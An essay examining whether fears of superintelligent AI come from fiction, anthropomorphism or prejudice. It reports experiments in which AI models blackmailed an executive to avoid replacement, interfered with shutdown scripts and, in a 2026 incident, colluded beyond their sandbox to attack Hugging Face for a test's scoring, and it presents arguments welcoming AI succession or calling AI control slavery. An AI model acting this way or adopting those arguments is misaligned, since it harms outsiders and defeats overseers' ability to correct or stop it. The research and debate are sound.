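A plot also provides a villain, a motive and a sequence of events. These details make a prediction more convincing, but they should make it less likely, since each one also has to come true. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break would happen that year. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though the first question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion.

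A film about a defence computer that wakes up, decides people are a threat and launches missiles could have the same effect. Its story may seem more probable than the general claim that people might lose control of AI, although it describes only one of the many ways that could happen. Worried researchers who publish detailed scenarios risk creating the same impression. *AI 2027*, a well-known example, includes an AI system that secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

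### Experiments on fiction and opinion

These biases make it plausible that fiction raises people's estimates of the danger, but they don't show that it does. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if science fiction had not "primed us with visions of killer robots" (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018).

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey experiment, published in 2018 and summarised by them for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the participants answered the film questions first, so they had killer robots in mind when they were asked about weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots"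 changed people's attitudes.

Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and answering the questions about films first strengthened that opposition among the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, though their summary doesn't give its size. Carpenter had already found in an earlier survey that the label did not change opinions, and concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern rather than manufacturing it.

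The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons could run either way, because people who already distrust military technology may enjoy films that reflect that distrust. The effect of the reminder is better evidence that fiction plays a part, since the researchers varied the order of the questions, but it appeared in only a small part of the sample. It may still matter for AI researchers, who are probably more like the fans than like the average American. Wanting to ban a weapon is also very different from expecting a superintelligence to cause human extinction.

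Fiction can change some political judgments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found in three experiments that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. The experiments were not about AI.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how people use stories about AI. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked them separately what they expected to happen.

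Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, but the group described the bad futures vividly, and many students mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" The students described the good futures briefly and vaguely, with examples such as better healthcare and more security.

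Despite this, the students did not usually take the films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the problems might be real. If vividness alone determined what people expected, the students should have predicted the robot wars they described so easily. But interviews can't measure how much the films affected them, and the milder worries may have come partly from the same films.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether fiction makes AI researchers more afraid. The closest study is *What AI researchers read*, a pilot project that interviewed twenty researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. It identified six areas of AI in which literature plays a role, including choice of career and research topic, ethical thinking and ideas about the future. This supports the general claim that fiction influences the field, but the study did not compare how much researchers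 with different reading habits feared AI.

The personal histories of the worried scientists are evidence against the simple claim that their fears come from science fiction. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and Bengio then worked on AI for almost four decades before its dangers alarmed him. Science fiction was around that whole time, so it can't by itself explain why he changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. It might have made the dangerous interpretation come to mind more readily once he was looking for one. But sceptics know the same stories. LeCun, who puts the risk of extinction close to zero, has said that *2001* fascinated him as a boy.

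### Films that mislead in both directions

People who worry about superintelligence have long complained about films. In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He objected that films aren't evidence. Their writers choose events that make a good story and show them as simply happening, while a forecaster has to consider many possible events and how likely each is. Bengio has also complained that the *Terminator* films don't match how AI systems work.

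The typical science fiction plot differs from the technical argument in its motive, pace and outcome. In *The Terminator*, a defence network becomes self-aware, turns on humanity and fights a long war with robots that look like people. The technical argument doesn't depend on hatred, self-awareness or war, and people might lose control of AI very quickly or over decades. A superintelligence that wanted to kill people would have little reason to fight them with robots if it could design a deadly virus.

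Some fiction is much closer to the argument. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL attacks the crew because they plan to disconnect him, which he believes would endanger the mission. In the 1966 novel *Colossus*, a defence computer prevents war, as its makers intended, by taking over the world. The worried scientists' scenario therefore has something in common with science fiction, but their defenders can reply that the argument depends on its premises, which readers can examine without reference to the stories.

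Fiction can also make people too optimistic. In 2002 Bostrom described a "good-story bias". He pointed out that hardly any films show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because such a story would have no heroes and little plot. Audiences instead see people defeat the robots, often at the last minute. These victories are then easy to imagine, which can make them seem more likely (the availability heuristic). Someone whose expectations came from films might therefore overestimate humanity's chances and expect a villain who reveals himself in time to be stopped.

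Association with fiction can also make a real possibility sound silly. Novelists wrote about travel to the Moon long before anyone went there. It isn't clear whether fiction makes people overestimate or underestimate the danger overall, and the effect may differ between film fans and people who dismiss the subject because it reminds them of a film.

### Stories about AI in the training data

Fiction may also affect how AI systems behave. Developers train language models on internet text that includes stories in which AI systems lie, seize power or kill people to avoid being switched off. A model that learns to predict how an AI behaves in these stories might behave the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

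Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile characters such as HAL, and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. For the other two, they added artificially generated documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents were about AI systems that misbehaved, and the other's were about AI systems that behaved well in dangerous situations.

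They then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 questions, while the other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer.

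| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the bad answer half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The added stories of bad behaviour also had no effect on the other questions. The evidence that existing text does harm comes mainly from the second model, which gave fewer bad answers after the researchers removed the discussion of AI. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than either adding bad ones or removing that discussion.

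Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as chat assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may have made such behaviour easier to correct in later training.

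The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The researchers removed news and technical writing on AI safety as well as stories, and they added imitation research papers as well as science fiction and film plots. If text about dangerous AI makes models behave worse, scientists' warnings may contribute too. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing an answer on a test is much easier than carrying out a harmful plan. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

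Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for the behaviour of its own models. In tests with invented scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from other parts of the training, or the safety training might not have covered situations in which the model acts on its own. They think the last is largely responsible. In their view, a model without suitable training treats the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects an AI in such a story to behave. They write that it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

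They found some support for this. In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. They also trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

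Good stories help, but that doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model without stories, using conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. This fits their explanation that the safety training had gaps, but it gives little evidence about what had shaped the model's behaviour where that training was lacking. They also don't know whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would work, or only a particular kind.

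Public accounts were less cautious. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes a post on X in which the company said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, dropped the word "believe". On 3 October 2026 the technology site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

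If the explanation is right, fiction is one cause of the danger as well as a possible cause of the fear. That would weaken a debunking argument, because the stories would be connected to whether the danger is real. But the connection may be weak, and developers may be able to remove it with little effort. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of adding examples of good AI behaviour by including them only in the last tenth of the initial training. Adding these examples also worked better than removing the discussion of AI, so worried scientists have little reason to stop publishing warnings.

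The explanation also weakens one argument for worrying, in which some people treat a model's attempt to avoid shutdown as evidence of instrumental convergence. A model that imitates a fictional character may not have worked out that staying on would help it reach a goal. Engineers would need to know which process caused the behaviour in order to fix it, but a capable system that imitated HAL could do the same harm, including blackmail, as one that had reasoned its way to the same behaviour.

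## Do the fears project human drives onto machines?

Screenwriters usually give a dangerous machine motives that audiences recognise, such as fear, pride or resentment. Some critics think worried scientists do the same without noticing. In their view, a real superintelligence would have no natural wish to rule people, and anyone who expects it to have one is describing human beings.

### Alpha males and orangutans

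In 2015, when the website Edge asked writers and scientists about machines that think, Steven Pinker argued that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said that being clever is different from wanting something. He attributed tyrants and serial killers to the way natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate. He found it telling that the forecasters never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

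The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun set out the evolutionary argument at more length in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American. Our ancestors lived in groups in which intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and rank helped them have more offspring. People therefore tend to confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. But intelligence is a useful adaptation, like horns, and neither creates that urge by itself. Animals also have an instinct to survive, because those without one left few descendants. Zador and LeCun concluded that AI systems, which have not gone through natural selection, need not have such an instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that evolution had built the desire to dominate into chimpanzees and baboons but not into orangutans, which are also clever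 but live mostly alone.

The charge of projection is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would want to rule simply because it was intelligent. Worried scientists sometimes invite the charge by talking about AI in human terms. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, because a baby's influence over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

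But an animal can be dangerous without caring about rank. Polar bears, for example, live mostly alone and kill seals for food. The evolutionary argument therefore counters the fear that machines will compete for status as chimpanzees do, but not the fear that they will want something else and find people in the way. Pinker's distinction between being clever and wanting something is also close to the orthogonality thesis, which worried scientists give as a reason for concern because it implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a desire for conquest.

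### LeCun's plan for safe machines

In the autumn of 2026, LeCun was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He was also unconcerned about AI agents' recent attacks on real companies, blaming poor oversight and design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed".

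Yann LeCun repeated the point in Seoul on 12 October. According to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems were not clever enough to control humanity. He thought they mostly reproduced existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. He expected AI to advance gradually in different fields, so no superhuman system would suddenly appear. He also said that developing AI would be safer than building jets if proper safety standards were in place.

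LeCun has long compared AI to aircraft. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports an earlier version of the comparison, in which he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers did make jets very safe, but partly by investigating crashes. The comparison is less reassuring if people might be unable to recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure.

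He is surprisingly pessimistic about today's commercial AI systems. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* quotes him calling large language models inherently unsafe and saying he doesn't think they can become reliable. Developers can train them to give fewer dangerous answers, but he regards this as a soft constraint that could always fail in an unfamiliar situation. He mentions coding agents that have mistakenly erased hard disks.

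LeCun's alternative is "objective-driven AI". The system would have a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes an action. Given a task, the system would simulate many possible sequences of actions, discard any that it predicted would break a safety constraint, and choose the remaining sequence that came closest to achieving the task. LeCun says the system would by construction be unable to violate the constraints, because they would be part of its objective.

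Suppose a household robot has to fetch coffee and could take a short route past a toddler or a longer one around the table. If it predicts that the short route would lead to a collision, it takes the longer one. This works only if the prediction is accurate and somebody has included a constraint against hitting children. Without a constraint against disabling its off switch, the robot could accept a plan that involved doing so. LeCun concedes that engineers might design the cost function, the formula that scores outcomes, badly, or that the world model might predict wrongly. He believes they could find and correct such faults more easily than faults in a language model. He may be right, but a badly designed cost function is a form of misalignment.

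The design is also at an early stage. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports LeCun's prediction that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand and act in the physical world. One example, published in March 2026, is a small model with 15 million adjustable numbers. 鉅亨網 reports that it succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as Push-T, in which a system pushes a T-shaped block into position. This is some evidence that planning with a world model works, but little evidence about whether safety constraints would hold in a far more capable system.

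LeCun wrote on LinkedIn in August 2025 that built-in objectives and guardrails would be the AI equivalent of instincts or drives in animals. He therefore accepts that future machines could have something like drives, but disagrees with the worried scientists about how well engineers could choose them.

### A robot that only wants to fetch coffee

Stuart Russell answered Zador and LeCun in a public Facebook discussion soon after their essay appeared. He described a toy world in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, but the robot can press a button that disables the person first. The robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the chance that the person would have switched it off.

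Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button, which removes that risk. It therefore presses the button, even though it has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power. If the designers subtract 0.02 points for pressing the button, the expected score for pressing it falls to 0.98 and the robot leaves the person alone.

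LeCun replied that only someone unbelievably stupid would leave out such a safeguard, and that the robot would have no reason to resist being switched off once it had delivered the coffee. Both replies work for this robot, but designers of a more capable system would have to make the safeguard cover every harmful shortcut the system might find, including ones they had not thought of. The second reply also doesn't apply to a system that manages a company's investments, because that task never ends.

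People worried about superintelligent AI can make its goals sound like human drives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's warning about machines with their own "preservation goals". The phrase sounds like an instinct, but a machine could also have such a goal merely because it needs to keep running to achieve another goal (instrumental convergence).

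### How a machine could acquire drives without evolving

Zador and LeCun are right that AI systems did not evolve as animals did, but training resembles natural selection in one way. Evolution preserved genes that helped animals to reproduce, much as training preserves changes to a model that earn more reward. Both select behaviour by its results, regardless of what drives it. People evolved a taste for sugar rather than a wish to spread their genes, and many now satisfy that taste with artificially sweetened soda. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through a task usually earns no reward, so training can strengthen a general habit of getting around obstacles, including those that developers put there on purpose.

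Training resembles natural selection only in part. An animal that dies young leaves no descendants, but developers constantly stop and restart a model during training without making its behaviour any less likely to survive. Ordinary training also involves nothing like a contest for mates. It therefore gives more reason to expect that a model will persist doggedly at tasks than that it will want status or fear death.

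Although AI systems have no evolutionary past, selection could also continue to shape them after training. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competing companies will keep and copy the systems that help them win, and that selfish or deceptive systems may have an advantage. This is speculative, because buyers and regulators would also select systems and might prefer trustworthy ones.

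Critics in 2019 had less reason to consider another possible source of human-like behaviour, the text that language models are trained on. The models did not evolve, but people with evolved drives wrote that text, and stories about evil AI are only a small part of it. To predict what an ambitious manager or a frightened prisoner will write next, a model has to learn something about how such people behave, and it may reproduce those patterns when it acts.

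In an early study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues asked models thousands of questions about their preferences. Larger models more often expressed a wish to gain resources and preserve their goals, and more training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. A model that says it wants to stay on may do nothing about it. Still, because language models learn from human writing, guessing how a human would react is a more sensible way to predict their behaviour than a chess program's.

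### Treating AI as a mere machine

Some of the most alarmed writers condemn anthropomorphism as firmly as Pinker does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the claim that AI systems will resent having worked hard without pay and will take revenge, even though it supports their conclusion. They argue in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuits that produce resentment in people.

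Yudkowsky and Soares warn equally against the opposite error, which they call mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, rigid and blind to consequences. One example is the story of an AI that wipes out humanity in carrying out its task, never realising that people would have objected. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable system would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care.

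The argument for fearing superintelligent AI doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anything, which answers another of Pinker's objections. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he mocked the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet so stupid that it causes havoc by misunderstanding an instruction. He was right to find this implausible.

Garry Kasparov is their main example of someone who made the mistake. In 1989 he said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" and expected that no program would ever have intuition or imagination. In 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match and decided that the computer played without a plan when it had nothing concrete to calculate. He thought it would be a few years before a machine could beat him, but he lost the rematch a year later.

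Deep Blue did not love chess or want to prove itself. A human player who lost those motives would probably play badly, but the program found strong moves by searching. Kasparov had imagined a computer as a human player with some parts missing. Pinker, Zador and LeCun risk the same mistake if they infer that a machine without testosterone or a survival instinct will not do what those cause people to do, since it might do the same things for some other reason.

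The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1971 that it is reasonable to say a chess computer wants to protect its queen if saying so helps predict its moves. But Deep Blue also gives LeCun some support, because its designers chose its goal and it never tried to do anything except win at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a strange new kind of entity that is probably indifferent to people, but avoiding both errors isn't enough to establish that prediction.

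### How to tell a drive from a goal

An AI system that resists being switched off might have something like a human drive to survive for its own sake. It might be pursuing a goal that shutdown would interrupt. Or it might be imitating what a person or a fictional machine would do. The same act fits all three explanations, so researchers learn more by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

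| Change to the situation | Drive to survive | Pursuit of a set goal | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement will carry on with the same goal | Still resists | Has little reason to resist | Depends on how the scene reads |
| The instructions put shutdown before the task | Probably still resists | Stops resisting | Probably plays an obedient assistant |
| The prompt makes shutdown sound like death | Resists more | Little change | Resists more |

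These predictions are rough because a real system could combine all three. A drive is especially hard to tell from an imitation of one by behaviour alone.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for an invented firm and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read that the firm was changing its strategy and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon. Other messages showed that the executive was having an affair. The model could send emails without approval.

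Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Some of the reasoning sounded like fear of death. GPT-4.5, for example, wrote that it had to act because its existence was under threat.

When the researchers then removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models refrained from blackmail. But some still blackmailed when the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal. A system pursuing only that goal would have had little reason to do this, so the result favours a human-like drive or the imitation of one. In a related test, models leaked confidential documents to a rival that shared their assigned goal, even though nobody was threatening to replace them, which fits the pursuit of a set goal much better than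 a wish to survive.

Critics objected that the scenes were contrived. The emails supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left the model few other ways to stop the replacement. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this, comparing it to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a weapon shown early in a play should go off later. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The rates are therefore almost useless for estimating how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

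Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raised a broader objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers read more into the animals' gestures than was there. They criticised the AI research for relying on striking anecdotes, using weak controls and attributing human mental states to models. The blackmail study did include control conditions, so it is stronger evidence than an anecdote. But the objection to its language still applies, because a model's writing about its existence does not show that it values existing.

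The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing a part in a harmless fiction, since one might then expect more blackmail when it thought the scene was fictional. It does not count against imitation in general, because a model could imitate a threatened employee without treating the scene as a game. What a model writes about its beliefs may also be inaccurate.

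Murray Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that the behaviour could do harm even if it were role play.

Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported almost no behaviour of this kind, though the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to that recognition, misbehaviour increased in some tests. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement would remain if the model did not recognise the tests. In later Anthropic experiments, training on ethical advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour in such tests, which suggests that any tendency behind it was not deeply fixed. This makes imitation or a gap in the training a more likely explanation than a drive that comes automatically with intelligence.

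### Palisade's shutdown tests

LeCun once told the BBC that even a very advanced AI would run in a data centre "with an off switch", as Mogg reported on the site Digital Trends. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would interfere with such a switch. It gave them a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would cause the machine to shut down. The models were able to interfere with the program that would carry out the shutdown.

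OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials when its instructions didn't tell it to allow shutdown. When they did, it still interfered in 7 of 100, while OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction, but without it Claude interfered in 3 trials and Gemini in 9.

One sentence thus prevented most of o3's interference. This makes sense if o3 was mainly trying to finish its list of problems, but it would be odd if the model had anything like a person's fear of death. Palisade suggested that developers may accidentally reward models during training more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions.

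Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models might have been confused about which instruction mattered more, because Palisade had told them both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, even if it left problems unfinished, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. This strongly favours the explanation that the models were pursuing a goal they had been set, in a fairly innocent way. It also shows that an assistant can override an off switch because of ambiguous instructions, which is a problem if the assistant controls anything important.

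*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade's follow-up study, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, and in one arrangement the rate reached 97%. Clearer and more emphatic instructions generally reduced interference. But the models' behaviour also changed with how strongly the wording suggested self-preservation, which a tendency to finish the assigned task wouldn't explain. Imitation could plausibly explain this sensitivity, though the experiment can't rule out a learned drive. The models had only a few easy maths problems to finish, and the test gave them no long-term plans to protect.

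### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious of these cases, the July 2026 attack that alarmed Christiano, had a real victim, not one invented by researchers. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR examined the messages and reasoning of the OpenAI agents involved. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

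METR found that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers. This supports the explanation that they were pursuing a set goal, since an agent rewarded for a high score can use information about the scoring whether or not it cares about its own survival or its power over people. It is less clear whether human-like drives were also involved. The agents cooperated on a large scale, but cooperation can help with a shared task without any loyalty, and they may have picked up some of their methods from human writing about hacking. METR also had to infer their motives from records of what they wrote and did.

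LeCun's comment that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" therefore supports part of the worried scientists' argument. OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack Hugging Face, so his description makes sense only if the request was to do well in the test. In that case, the agents harmed an outsider while pursuing an assigned goal, and they didn't need an alpha male's psychology to do it. He may still be right that a better sandbox would have prevented the attack. JRJ's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) reports his view that such incidents mainly reveal faults in existing safeguards, which better architecture and safety engineering can fix. Whether engineers can keep fixing them depends on how quickly the agents improve, because finding faults in safeguards is one of the skills a cybersecurity test rewards.

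## Is the fear a demand that humans stay dominant?

A person could be prejudiced against machines without attributing human drives to them. Some critics think such prejudice underlies the fear of superintelligent AI. They believe worried scientists object less to anything AI would do than to the possibility that beings unlike themselves could outrank them.

Some of these critics expect AI to be about as law-abiding as people are, and conclude that only prejudice could explain so much fear of it. Others expect AI to replace humanity and think people should welcome this.

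### Hanson on "othering"

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, argues in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* that "othering" AI is becoming respectable. To "other" a group is to mark it out for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it seems different. Hanson writes that most people say they disapprove of such discrimination, even against animals. He attributes the othering of AI partly to prejudice, since some people recoil from "the very idea of a metal mind", and partly to fear of change. Nobody knows what future AI systems will be like, and he thinks this uncertainty makes people more afraid.

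Hanson added an evolutionary explanation in a second essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). Evolution gave people an instinctive fear of strange and powerful rivals, but he thinks this fear is misplaced with AI because AI systems are "literally our descendants". For at least ten thousand years, he argues, people have passed on their behaviour mostly through culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AI systems human habits and values, such as friendship, art, law and liberty, and those systems will pass them on to those they help build.

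Hanson compares the worried scientists to someone who wants to stop anyone from ever leaving Earth, because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. He thinks such a ban would be a mistake, since the people in space would be descendants of people on Earth.

The claim about descent is doubtful. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post, accuses Hanson of missing a basic distinction between culture and DNA, which do spread in different ways. A woman who teaches her language to a neighbour's son passes on some of her culture, but he isn't her descendant in the sense that explains why parents protect their children. Kinship wouldn't make AI safe either. Selim I became Ottoman sultan in 1512 by overthrowing his father. The ban on leaving Earth sounds silly mainly because nobody has given a reason to expect people in space to be murderous, whereas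 the worried scientists do give reasons to expect AI to be dangerous.

### Children, successors and people

The phrase "mind children" comes from the title of a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He expected people to benefit from intelligent machines for a while. He looked forward to the machines then leaving to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

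Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, uses the word "succession" for AI systems replacing humans as the beings who direct the future. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes him as saying in a talk in Shanghai, "I don't think we should fear succession." In 2025 he told an audience in Edmonton to approach AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He has also said that people and organisations who benefit from the fear have stoked it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

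Sutton gave his reasons for expecting succession in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide on its behalf how the world should be run. He also said that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

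A worried scientist could agree with much of this. Sutton expects people to lose control and disagrees mainly about whether they should mind. His argument that succession is inevitable doesn't settle that, because people don't welcome everything they can't avoid. Most people go to the doctor, for example, even though everyone dies eventually. Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even someone who shares these cosmic ambitions has no reason to hurry. He says a future civilisation would lose at most a few galaxies for each year of delay.

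The best-known version of the charge comes from an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, describes it in *Life 3.0* (2017). By his account, Page believed that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark also says that Page called Musk "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species.

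Musk told a harsher version in court in 2026, when he was suing OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* quotes him as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine as long as AI survived. Tegmark's account supports Musk about the insult but not about this remark, which goes much further than expecting free digital minds to behave well. The story also helped Musk's case, because he offered it as his reason for founding OpenAI as a non-profit. The jury rejected his claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't settle what Page said at a party years earlier.

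In the same testimony, Musk compared AI to a child too. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports him saying that parents can't really control a very smart child who has grown up, but can try to instil the right values before then. The comparison can therefore support worrying about AI as well as welcoming it, since parents can worry about how a child will turn out without being prejudiced against children.

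The physicist David Deutsch objects more to the treatment of AI than to the fear of it. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that a true AGI would be a person, because it could create new explanations as people do. He concluded that restricting what it could think would be slavery, and dangerous because creative beings would not stay enslaved for ever. Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

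If AI systems become people in Deutsch's sense, this is a serious objection to some ways of controlling them. But it doesn't show that they would be harmless. Hanson agrees that enslaving AI systems capable of resenting it could cause a very destructive revolt. His conclusion is the opposite of the worried scientists', since he thinks the main risk of such a revolt comes from people who might refuse to free AI out of fear.

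### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written a version of the danger argument himself, but he takes the charge of othering seriously. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, quotes Hanson as saying that "hate" and "intolerance" are not overly strong terms for the attitude. He then reconstructs Hanson's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Worried people fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
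2. In fact, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do or be any of these things.
3. The greater fear of AIs is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

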